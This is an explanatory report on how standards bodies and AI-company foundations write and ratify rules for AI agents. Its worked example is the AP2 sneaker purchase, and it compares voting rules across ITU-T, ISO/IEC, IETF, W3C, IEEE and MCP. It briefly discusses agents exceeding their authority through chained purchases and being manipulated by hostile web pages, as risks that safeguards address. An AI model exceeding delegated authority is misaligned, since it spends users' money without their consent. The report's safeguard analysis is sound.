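# Which standards bodies will write the technical rules for AI agents, and whether the venue matters

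## How a safety requirement for AI agents becomes binding

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools, websites or other agents. For example, an agent can book a table at a restaurant that a chatbot would only recommend. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the conventional code that gives the model its tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria. To be included, each of its 30 prominent products had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and cope with vague instructions.

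Agents from different companies need shared rules before they can deal with one another, and several standards bodies are now writing them. These bodies publish agreed technical specifications and have set rules for who can take part and how decisions are made. Those working on agents include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency; ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations; the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's protocols; the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C); the engineers' association IEEE; and foundations run by industry. Most of their standards are voluntary, so a company that ignores one usually breaks no law. A safety feature in a standard becomes binding only when someone else has a reason to insist on it.

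### A purchase by an AI agent

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, size 9, while she is at work. The order comes from the sample data in *Agent Authorization*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

The agent first has to find the shop's own agent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves that step, along with catalogues and basket changes, to other protocols. One candidate is A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, but *AI Identity* (2026) points out that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols.

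Next, the agent proves who it is and shows what it is allowed to do. Authentication establishes who sent a request, while authorisation determines whether policy and the user's delegation allow it (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). An agent that logs in with its user's shop password passes authentication and can then buy anything in the shop. The danger grows with the number of credentials an agent holds. A single agent may hold credentials for email, cloud systems and payments at once, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which recommends issuing a credential only for the specific action the agent is about to perform.

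AP2 handles authority with signed permissions called mandates. Before leaving for work, the user reads the terms on a "trusted surface", a confirmation screen that runs on ordinary deterministic code and that no language model may operate. She approves an "open" mandate, which names the acceptable shoe, the quantity and the permitted shop, and expires an hour after issue. It also contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. When the shoes go on sale, the shop sends a signed description of the basket. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate, which ties the user's permission to a cryptographic fingerprint of that exact basket, and presents both mandates to the shop. The shop checks the fingerprint and every limit, and must refuse the sale if it does not recognise a type of limit.

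A linked mandate for the payment goes to the credential provider, which holds the card details and checks the mandate before releasing anything. The shop and its payment processor each return a signed receipt containing a fingerprint of the mandate they received. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw.

AP2 also has a mode in which the user is present, sees the finished basket and approves it directly. On the sample screen, the user is buying one adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150 and has to confirm the purchase.

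### Six safety properties

Six properties keep a purchase like this one safe: identity, limited and revocable authority, human confirmation, auditable records, the ability to stop the agent, and tested limits on its behaviour. A requirement is testable if an outsider can check it and get a pass or a fail. A specification can make each property mandatory, recommended or optional, or leave it out of scope. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and the last column shows how AP2's two core documents treat each property.

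| Property | What a testable requirement would look like | Status in AP2 v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The shop checks each request's signature against a known key, and a forged request fails. | Mandatory for autonomous purchases: the open mandate contains the agent's key |
| Limited and revocable authority | The shop refuses any purchase outside the written limits, or made more than a minute after the user withdraws permission. | Checking limits is mandatory; the field that holds them is optional; the shortest workable expiry is recommended; no message for early withdrawal |
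| Human confirmation | No payment above $50 goes through until the user has approved the exact total on a screen outside the agent's control. | Approval of a mandate is mandatory; approval of the final basket is optional |
| Auditable records | From the records alone, an examiner can establish who approved what and can detect an altered entry. | Signed receipts are mandatory; retention and retrieval are out of scope |
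| Ability to stop | Within five seconds of a stop command, the agent and every agent it has started cease to act. | Not covered |
| Tested limits on behaviour | In 1,000 trials with hostile web pages the agent makes no unauthorised purchase, and its maker publishes the result. | Not covered |

The two empty rows follow from AP2's design. Its designers assume that the shopping agent is "a potential attacker", so they put the safeguards in the other parties' code. These safeguards protect the payment but do little about what else the agent does before it pays.

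Existing products are weakest in much the same areas. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop, and some business platforms only let users halt every agent at once. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only seven products published stable identifiers and network addresses, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Their index covers what companies had made public by the end of 2025, and they ran no tests of their own. Some of these features may therefore exist undocumented, though a shop or regulator would find it hard to rely on them.

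An agent can also exceed its authority through a series of actions that are each permissible alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named two main unsolved problems: enforcement at the moment of action, and "aggregation bounds", or limits on what such a series may add up to. AP2 has one such limit, which forbids the agent to present an open mandate a second time unless the first attempt was rejected. This should prevent it from buying two pairs of shoes from two shops. But the rule applies to the agent, and a shop that sees only its own sale cannot tell whether the agent has obeyed.

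Human confirmation can also fail because people who face too many prompts stop reading them. In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a participant in the organisation's work raised this "prompt fatigue" and asked how to keep humans in the loop. The participant's personal opinion was that communication between people and their agents needs little standardisation, since each product handles it differently, and that the effort should go into agent-to-agent and agent-to-tool communication. A working group that limited its scope in this way might well produce a data field recording that a human had agreed, with no rule about what the human saw.

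### Types of standard and the strength of their wording

AP2 is a protocol standard, which specifies the messages that systems exchange. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, sets procedures for an organisation, such as how it assigns responsibility and assesses risk. An auditor can certify an organisation to this kind of standard even if its agent has no stop button. A third type, the test or evaluation standard, specifies how to measure behaviour, including which trials to run, under what conditions, and what score counts as a pass.

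Much of the assurance available today concerns the organisation behind an agent. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents, lists several compliance certifications and an outside penetration test, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns for similar reasons against treating voluntary frameworks, intergovernmental recommendations, management-system standards and law as interchangeable.

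Within a specification, the strength of a requirement depends on a few capitalised words. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defined them for the IETF, and AP2's documents use them too. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason, once the implementer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY marks a feature as optional. Even a MUST binds only those who claim to follow the specification, so a shop that has never adopted AP2 does not have to check mandates.

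Two of Bradner's less familiar rules bear on safety. The first is that a specification may use MUST only where systems need it to work together, or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. Two agents can exchange messages without a stop command, so anyone who proposes a mandatory one has to convince others that it is needed to limit harm. The second is that software with an optional feature must still work with software that lacks it. If agent signatures are a MAY, a website that supports them still has to work with agents that don't send them, and an agent's maker loses little by leaving them out.

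### Routes from voluntary to binding

The US government has kept to voluntary measures for agent standards, so any binding requirement has to come from elsewhere. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) offers guidelines to inform industry-led standards. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that when NIST asked for comments on agent security, respondents widely agreed that established security practice needs adapting for agents, and some wanted the government to promote standards.

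Market adoption is often the fastest way for a requirement to become binding. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index supported MCP, a protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data, although no law required it. Agents without MCP can reach fewer tools, which gives companies enough reason to support it. Market pressure has been weaker for request signing. An internet standard for signing web requests had already been published, but only ChatGPT Agent used it. The likely reason is that a connection benefits the company that builds it, whereas a signature mainly benefits the website receiving it.

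Contracts can make a safety requirement binding where market pressure does not. EMVCo, the technical body behind payment-card specifications, already approves products and recognises test laboratories, and it has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would show the parties to a card payment what the consumer authorised the agent to do, information that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange today. If the card networks wrote such a framework into their own rules, a shop that wanted to accept card payments from agents would have to comply. Governments have similar leverage when they buy services. Agent makers cite FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for the cloud services it buys, as one of their assurance standards, but it concerns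 cloud security and covers little of how an agent behaves.

Certification turns a standard into something a buyer can ask for. It works only if the standard is precise, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that assessors need concrete, measurable norms. A requirement for "meaningful human control" would have to be restated as something an assessor can measure, such as whether the agent can be stopped within five seconds.

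Legislators can also attach legal consequences to a standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that EU law sets the results a product must achieve, and standards specify reproducible ways to demonstrate them. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites research on other products that found those ways slower and more expensive, and adds that courts already regard harmonised standards as "part of EU law". In the United States, compliance with the same voluntary framework carries different legal weight and protection from one state to the next, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives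 or Obligations?*, which compares laws in Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana.

Even if no statute mentions a standard, it may be used as evidence in court after something has gone wrong. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a standard can help show what reasonable care involves. Standards are weaker evidence than legislation. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, breach of a statute meant to prevent the harm in question can be powerful or even conclusive proof of negligence. Common practice does not settle what counts as reasonable care either. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of due care, even though tugs commonly sailed without one.

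Sources differ somewhat on how far courts defer to standards. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that courts already use NIST's AI risk management framework to define the standard of care. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), which surveyed reported decisions, found that compliance is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself. Both findings can hold if judges consult standards without letting them decide the case, and the survey is the stronger evidence on how such cases end. A standard's wording would probably matter too. A company that ignored a SHOULD and has no record of weighing the consequences would find that hard to defend, while one that skipped a MAY could show that the text made the step optional.

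### Technical work, governance work and the choice of forum

People in standards bodies commonly separate technical work, which defines formats and mechanisms, from governance work, which settles who must use them, when, and who answers for failures. The format of AP2's receipt is a technical matter. Governance questions include how long the shop must keep the receipt, who may demand to see it, and who pays if the wrong shoes arrive. AP2 places retention, retrieval and dispute handling outside its scope.

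Technical and governance questions overlap more than the definitions suggest. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* observes that drafters choose their verbs carefully because verbs "encode obligations", and a MUST decides who has to do what. AP2's ban on language models in the confirmation screen is an engineering detail that also protects the user's say over her own money. A working group whose charter, the document that fixes what it may work on, confines it to technical matters can therefore settle a governance question through its choice of verb. It can also declare the question out of scope, in which case the question may remain unsettled.

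One could in principle test whether the forum matters by submitting the same proposal to several forums and comparing the results. For example, a rule that the user must approve the exact total of every purchase above a set sum could go, at the same time and with the same backers, to a body where governments vote, one where engineers look for rough consensus, and one that companies run. The rule might become a requirement (MUST) in one, a recommendation (SHOULD) in another, and be declared out of scope in the third. A sceptic would expect products to behave the same anyway, because many of the same companies attend all three and build only what suits them. The comparison therefore has to cover what products do as well as what the texts require.

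Nobody runs controlled experiments on whether the venue matters, and real cases differ in more than the venue. In agent payments, for example, Google has contributed its protocol, AP2, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. EMVCo, which Mastercard and Visa partly own, is drafting its own framework for much the same problem. If the two texts end up alike, the overlap in membership could explain it as easily as the venue not mattering.

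## Membership, voting and government influence in the main standards bodies

One possible safety rule is "an agent MUST obtain confirmation before an irreversible payment". It would cover a cryptocurrency transfer, which nobody can reverse, but probably not a card purchase, which the user can dispute. If 30 voters in each body (countries, companies or people, depending on the body) took a position on the rule and split 22 to 8 in favour, a majority of 73 per cent, it would pass in one body and fail in three. In the remaining two, the count would not settle the matter.

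The six venues are ITU-T, JTC 1, the IETF, the W3C, the IEEE Standards Association and projects at the Linux Foundation. ITU-T is the ITU's standardisation arm, and JTC 1 is the joint committee in which ISO and IEC write information technology standards. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source software and specifications, including MCP. The row on blocking assumes that 30 votes are cast.

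| | ITU-T | ISO/IEC JTC 1 | IETF | W3C | IEEE | Linux Foundation projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Governments; also companies, universities and other organisations | National bodies, one delegation per country | Any individual | Organisations, plus invited experts | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | Anyone may contribute; companies join as paying members |
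| Annual cost | CHF 31,800 for a company; CHF 10,600 for a single study group; CHF 3,975 for a university | Set by each national body | None, but meetings carry a fee | Dues vary with revenue and country; none for invited experts | Dues for voters, higher for organisations | None to contribute; a board seat can cost six figures |
| Who decides | Member States | National bodies | Working group chairs, then the steering group | Working groups, members' representatives and the Council | The balloting group, then the Standards Board | Maintainers |
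| What can block a text | Two Member States, or one under the traditional procedure | 8 votes | One unanswered objection; one steering group member, for a time | One formal objection, unless the Council overrules it | 8 votes | 15 votes, under majority rule |
| Role of governments | They vote | They act through national bodies | Officials take part as individuals | They may join as members | They may join like other organisations | No special role |
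| Patents | Holders offer licences free or on reasonable terms | Same policy as ITU-T | Participants disclose patents but need not license them | Participants license royalty-free | Holders are asked to promise licences on reasonable terms | Set by the project's licence, usually royalty-free |
| Price of the text | Free | Usually sold | Free | Free | Usually sold, some free | Free |
| Usual duration | Approval takes from four weeks once a draft is ready | Up to 36 months, plus one extension of 12 | No limit; often several years | No limit; often several years | Four years, extendable | Set by maintainers; often months |

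### Getting into the room

A company can join the ITU only if the government of the country where it is based approves its application, according to ITU's *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management*, a guide to joining the union's radio arm. International and regional organisations do not need this approval, according to ITU's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Members that pay the full fee of CHF 31,800 have access to every study group, the committees in which ITU-T does its drafting. An Associate pays a third of that and may contribute to one study group. Some applicants from developing countries pay as little as CHF 1,987.50.

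ISO and IEC have no company members. To take part, an agent maker has to persuade its national body to appoint one of the company's employees as an expert, who then acts in a personal capacity and does not speak for the country. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), outside organisations can also apply for a "liaison". The fullest kind lets them propose new work and comment on drafts, but not vote. It is open only to non-profit membership bodies that cover the world or a broad region, so a federation of consumer groups could qualify and propose the payment rule, but a single AI company could not.

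The IETF has no membership. People take part by subscribing to a working group's mailing list and joining the discussion. The W3C takes organisations as members, and each has one representative on its Advisory Committee, which reviews new charters and finished standards. W3C's *Process Document* (2023) includes this rule, and the 2025 revision kept it.

### ITU-T: two procedures and one switch between them

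ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations and has two procedures for approving them, which give a text the same status. ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) sets out the steps of the usual one, the alternative approval procedure. Once a study group agrees that a draft is mature, governments and member companies have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises anything more than typing errors, the draft passes without a further meeting. The payment rule could therefore become a Recommendation because its opponents missed the comment period.

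If substantive comments arrive, experts revise the draft, which then goes either to three more weeks of review or straight to a study group meeting. At the meeting, the chair seeks unopposed agreement. If there is none, each government consults the companies from its country that are present, and the draft passes if no more than one Member State opposes it. A draft that 28 Member States support and two oppose therefore fails.

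The traditional approval procedure is for texts with policy or regulatory implications. ITU (2024) requires a consultation first, in which only Member States may reply and at least 70 per cent of the replies must support going ahead. The payment rule passes this stage, with 22 of 30 replies (73 per cent) in favour. At the meeting that follows, however, any one of the eight governments can block the text, because their decision must be unopposed. A delegation that dislikes the text but would rather not block it can have its reservations noted in the Recommendation.

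Any Member State present at a study group meeting can also force a switch from the first procedure to the traditional one by declaring that a text has policy or regulatory implications. A government that would have lost by 29 to 1 can make that declaration and later oppose the text under a rule that lets a single objector block it. It would be easy to make the declaration about the payment rule, because a duty to ask the user before spending her money is plainly a matter of consumer protection as well as message formats. It would be harder to make it about a text that only defined the format of the confirmation message, so the ITU's rules give proposers a reason to leave out the part that says when an agent has to ask.

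The need for consensus also limits governments that want the ITU to do more. The DNS Research Federation recorded that members at the ITU's 2024 standardisation assembly failed to agree on a proposal that called the move to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, inherently insecure and sought ITU standards work on it.

### ISO/IEC: two tests for every ballot

JTC 1 used to add its own supplement to the ISO/IEC rules. Since 5 October 2026, a single rule book has covered both organisations. Rossi (2026) announced the change to members in May in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. The new rule book gives a project 36 months to reach its final vote, with one possible extension of a year. If the project misses that deadline, the central office cancels it automatically.

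In each committee, a country can choose to be a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute, or an observer, which may comment and attend. To start work on the payment rule, two thirds of the P-members voting have to agree, so a vote of 22 to 8 would meet the threshold. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also name experts to do the work.

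The experts then write a draft, and the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair also decides which interests count as important. Objectors have a right to be heard, but sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto".

After that the arithmetic takes over. The draft goes to every national body for a 12-week vote and, if it then needs technical changes, usually for a final vote of six weeks. Each time it has to pass two tests:

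- at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Neither count includes abstentions. If all 30 votes come from P-members, the payment rule passes the first test with 22/30, or 73.3 per cent, in favour. It fails the second because 8/30, or 26.7 per cent, are against, even though the committee had enough support to start the project. If the vote were 23 to 7, the share against would be 23.3 per cent and the rule would pass.

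The second test also counts votes from countries that did none of the work. Suppose P-members back the rule by 24 to 6, or 80 per cent, but four countries outside the committee vote against it. That makes 10 votes against out of 34, or 29.4 per cent, and the rule fails. The two-thirds test can block a rule in the opposite case, when countries outside the committee support it but too few P-members do.

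A vote against counts only if the country submits technical comments with it. If one of the eight countries voting against gave no technical reason, the result would be 22 to 7, or 24.1 per cent against, and the rule would pass. When a committee's leaders and a country cannot agree on whether its comments are technical, the dispute goes to the organisation's technical management board. A country worried about the rule's effect on its banks therefore also needs a technical objection for its vote against to count.

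After a lost ballot, the committee can still revise the draft and vote again, or turn it into a Technical Specification, which needs approval from only two thirds of the P-members. The same 22 to 8 vote would then pass. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, marked by "shall" where the IETF would write MUST, but it lacks the standing of an International Standard, to which World Trade Organization rules give special status. For an urgent market need, the committee can use a Publicly Available Specification, which can take over a document written elsewhere and needs only a simple majority, such as 16 votes to 14. It lasts six years at most unless the committee converts it into something else.

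A P-member that still objects can appeal on grounds that include public safety, but an appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or a risk to the organisation's reputation. Work continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

ITU-T, ISO and IEC share a patent policy. Participants should disclose any patents that a standard would need, and the patent holders state whether they will license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If the holder of a patent on a method of confirming payments refused to do so, ISO and IEC could not publish the standard without permission from their governing boards. They own the copyright in their standards and sell most of them, so a small shop may have to pay to read a rule it is supposed to check.

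### The IEEE: three quarters, counted twice

The IEEE Standards Association lets each project choose either an individual ballot, which gives each person one vote regardless of employer, or an entity ballot, which gives each organisation one vote regardless of how many engineers it sends.

The thresholds are the same. At least 75 per cent of the balloting group must return a ballot, and fewer than 30 per cent of those may abstain. Of the votes for or against, at least 75 per cent must be in favour. Suppose the payment rule goes to a group of 40, and 30 return ballots, with 22 in favour and 8 against. The 75 per cent return rate meets the requirement, but the rule fails because only 73.3 per cent of the votes are in favour.

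Opponents could also stop it by abstaining, since nine abstentions among the 30 replies would reach the 30 per cent limit. Or 11 of the 40 could decline to reply, which would leave the return rate too low, at 72.5 per cent, although the IEEE can extend the deadline. A failed first ballot mostly leads to more drafting. The people who voted no explain what would change their minds, a committee answers each comment, and the revised text goes to another vote. The IEEE's Standards Board gives final approval after checking that the process was fair, and anyone with a grievance about procedure can appeal.

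In an individual ballot, the eight could all work for one payments company, though balance rules limit how much of the group can come from any one type of interest, such as producers or users. In an entity ballot, they must be eight separate organisations. A safety rule that one large firm would dislike therefore has a better chance in an entity ballot, while a rule backed by many engineers but few of their employers has a better chance in an individual ballot.

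### The IETF: objections instead of votes

IETF working groups do not vote, and their chairs decide whether there is rough consensus. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), published as RFC 7282, argues that a group has rough consensus once it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. A proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may therefore lack rough consensus, if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. There may also be rough consensus when only five people are in favour, if the hundred against are just repeating a point that the group has already answered. Chairs can poll a room, as they did on agent proposals in 2026, but a poll only shows them where to look for disagreement.

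The chairs judge whether the group has answered the objections, so a 22 to 8 split does not decide the outcome by itself. Suppose the eight all object that "irreversible" is vague, and the group defines it as a payment that the payer's bank cannot recall. The chairs may then declare rough consensus even if all eight still object. But if one person points out that many agents will pay other agents at night, when no user is awake to confirm the payments, and the group has no answer, that single objection is enough to hold up the text.

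After the working group finishes a document, it goes to the whole IETF for a last call and then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group. The steering group's members, called area directors, each oversee part of the IETF's work. Any area director can block the document by entering a "Discuss", which stands until the document's writers resolve the point or the director withdraws it. The other directors can override a director who refuses to withdraw, but they seldom do. Anyone who thinks the working group's chairs misjudged the consensus can appeal to the responsible area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee.

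Resnick's document is influential but only informational, and it does not bind chairs. That could change under *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a July 2026 proposal for a formal statement of best current practice on how the organisation makes decisions, which would amend its working group rules. Meanwhile, the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* group is merging decades of amendments into replacements for the organisation's two basic rule documents. Its charter allows only "narrow updates", so the group is unlikely to introduce voting.

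The IETF's patent rule is also light. Participants must disclose patents they know would cover a contribution, but they do not have to license them. Working groups consider the disclosed licensing terms and often prefer technology that is free to use.

### The W3C: one objector and a Council

At the W3C, consensus means that a substantial number of people support a decision and nobody registers a Formal Objection. A single working group participant can therefore prevent consensus on the payment rule, whether the split is 22 to 8 or 29 to 1. The chair may still record a decision despite the dissent and move on, but the objection goes with the document to higher-level review.

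W3C staff, known as the Team, first try to resolve a formal objection. If they fail, they write a report for the W3C Council, which decides. The Council consists of the chief executive and the members of two elected bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. It seeks consensus but can decide by majority vote if its members disagree. The strength of the case can matter more than the number of objectors.

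Objections often concern what a group may work on. If a charter covers only how a browser signals to an agent that a page is requesting payment, a rule about when the agent must ask its user is out of scope before anyone has debated its merits. In August 2025, W3C added a "charter refinement" phase to its process, partly to resolve small disputes before they become Formal Objections (W3C, 2025). During this phase, people can file issues against a draft charter, and W3C must respond to each one. But according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*, the Team decides when to start the phase and may turn down a member's request for one. A supporter of the payment rule would benefit from taking part at this stage, since widening a charter later means reopening it.

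Organisations in a working group commit to license their essential patents royalty-free. They can exclude particular patents only by declaring them within set periods.

### Foundations: the people who merge the changes

Companies that join a Linux Foundation project at the highest membership level usually get a seat on its governing board. The board controls the budget, marketing and events, and normally leaves the specification to the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. A paying member can therefore fund a protocol without having a vote on its text, though many maintainers work for paying members.

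Under the charter that many of these projects use, a technical steering committee seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach it. Half of the members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. The payment rule would pass by 22 to 8, and opponents would need a 15 to 15 tie to stop it. Real committees are much smaller. In a committee of nine with five present, three votes are enough to adopt the rule or block it. Some projects give the final decision to one or two lead maintainers.

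The losing side's main remedy is to leave and publish a modified copy of the specification under another name, which the licence allows anyone to do. The threat to leave is credible if the losing side includes a company with many users, but not if it is a consumer group.

### What it takes to win over the eight

At ISO/IEC and the IEEE, supporters of the payment rule need only one opponent to abstain, which would make the count 22 to 7 and pass both bodies' tests. At the ITU, they need to win over seven of the eight opposing governments under the alternative procedure and all eight under the traditional one. A foundation's committee can ignore the eight governments' objections.

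The easiest way to win over an opponent of a rule is usually to soften its wording. Supporters could change MUST to SHOULD, exempt payments under $50, or let each company define "irreversible". One such concession may be enough to pass the rule at ISO/IEC or the IEEE. At the ITU, where nearly every government has to accept it, the rule would probably end up either weak or very general. The maintainers of a foundation's protocol can keep the strict version if they want it, but they don't have to listen to anyone who asks for it. High approval thresholds make it hard for a few companies to write a rule that suits only themselves, but equally hard to pass a rule that a few companies dislike.

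### Formal and practical influence

Governments have more formal power in the ITU than in the other main standards bodies. They set its priorities, as 179 of them did in November 2026 for work that includes AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). They also elect its secretary-general, and re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). But much of the technical expertise in the study groups comes from companies, and a government's delegation can include company employees. When such a delegation opposes the payment rule, an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the objection comes from the government or a company.

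In ISO/IEC, a government's influence depends on how its country organises its national body. China's is a government agency, while the American one, ANSI, is a private non-profit whose members include companies and federal agencies. Governments can also help in less visible ways, as when Japan's economy ministry commissioned the Japanese translation of Rossi's circular on the new rules. National bodies must consider all relevant domestic interests, but they judge for themselves whether they have done so.

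Government officials have the same standing as anyone else at the IETF. An engineer from a security agency can raise an objection on the mailing list, and other participants judge it by the argument behind it. The IETF does limit the influence of employers, however. A committee of volunteers drawn largely by lot selects the area directors, and no more than two of its voting members may come from the same employer. To qualify for the draw, most volunteers need to have attended several recent meetings. Meetings take place around the world three times a year, so it helps to have an employer who pays for attendance.

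In nearly all of these bodies, membership fees are small beside the salary of an engineer who follows one working group for three years. ISO/IEC count travel and the value of experts' time as part of the total cost of a standard. Large technology companies can afford to put people in all six venues at once, while a consumer group that supports the payment rule might afford one person in one of them. Joining the IETF mailing list is free, but the group would still have to pay for someone who can answer a detailed objection within a few days, month after month. ETSI, the European telecoms body, links money and influence more openly by tying a member company's voting weight to its turnover (ETSI, 2025).

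## Protocols written by AI companies at the Linux Foundation

MCP and A2A each began inside a single company. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, VS Code and ChatGPT have since adopted it, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. MCP followed on 9 December 2025, when the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) to house agent software. The AAIF started with two other projects: goose, an agent-building framework from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

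### Who pays and who decides

The eight founding Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Another 97 organisations joined in February 2026, including Huawei, JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Red Hat as Gold members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (Salivio, 2026) put the total at 146 and reported that Nalley, the new chair, works at AWS. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* announced a further intake, which would bring the total to 189 if no members have left.

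The Agentic AI Foundation charges less to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Level | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Dues for others | Say in the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | $370,000 | One seat each, with a limit of eight |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | May nominate candidates for a shared, elected seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | $10,000 to $95,000 | No seat, but may nominate people to committees |
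| Associate (approved non-profit, academic and government bodies) | None | None | No vote and no representation |

Eight companies hold all eight Platinum seats, so no other company can buy one. These seats bring influence over strategy, budget and the approval of new projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*. The board has appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each of these eight companies. The committee sets entry requirements for new projects and reviews applicants. If a rival to MCP applied to join, companies that have built products on MCP would review the application.

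Each project has its own governance, and the board does not write the protocols. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, a group of Core Maintainers makes the final decision on the protocol's text. Lead Maintainers rank above them, appoint them, and can veto decisions. Only the project's founders and their successors can be Lead Maintainers, and only Lead Maintainers may propose changes to the governance rules. The founders created MCP at Anthropic, so Anthropic employees held the veto at first.

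### How a tool call works

Suppose the shop that sells the gold sneakers runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications. Its tools create a basket, add an item and take payment. The user types into a host, such as a chatbot app, and a connector inside the host, called the client, exchanges messages with the shop. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the sequence:

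1. The client requests the shop's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts, such as a shoe size.
2. The host passes the list to the language model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The host may show the user what the model has chosen and let her refuse.
4. The client sends the call, with an access token if the shop requires one.
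5. The server checks the inputs and either does the work or returns a question. In the second case, the client repeats the call with the answer attached.
6. The server returns the result, and the client gives it to the model, which may then call another tool.

Since its July 2026 version, MCP has had no sessions, so a server does not have to keep a record of the client between calls. A shop's server, for example, returns a basket number, and the model includes it in each later call. Akamai, an internet security company, warned that attackers could exploit servers whose identifiers are predictable. The shop therefore needs to check that each basket belongs to the caller. MCP's text recommends this check but labels the passage as non-binding guidance.

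The user's approval in step 3 happens inside the host, where the shop can't see it, but the shop can add its own check in step 5. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomed this feature in the release post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project because it would let the company's tools confirm with the user before deleting data. However, the server receives only a message marked "accept", which the host's software could send without showing anyone a prompt. AP2's trusted confirmation screen addresses this weakness for payments.

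### How the specification changes

A consumer group could ask MCP's maintainers to adopt the previous section's rule on confirming irreversible payments. It would write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a type of design document that the project introduced in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anyone may submit one to the project's public repository. The project's *SEP Guidelines* then require the author to find a sponsor, build consensus and record dissenting opinions.

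Working group leaders can close a proposal that does not fit the project's roadmap if they give a written reason. The consumer group would have no vote at any stage, but it could appeal the decision to the Core Maintainers, who also decide whether an accepted proposal goes into the next release.

On 11 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project announced that it would publish two releases a year, on the last Tuesday of March and September. For the release on 28 September 2027, Core Maintainers would begin their reviews in late March, and the payment rule would have to be final by about mid-July. Developers would then build the changes into the official software development kits. In the last month, the project accepts only critical security fixes and repairs to serious defects, and these need a full vote of the Core Maintainers. A proposal that misses the July deadline waits for a later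 release.

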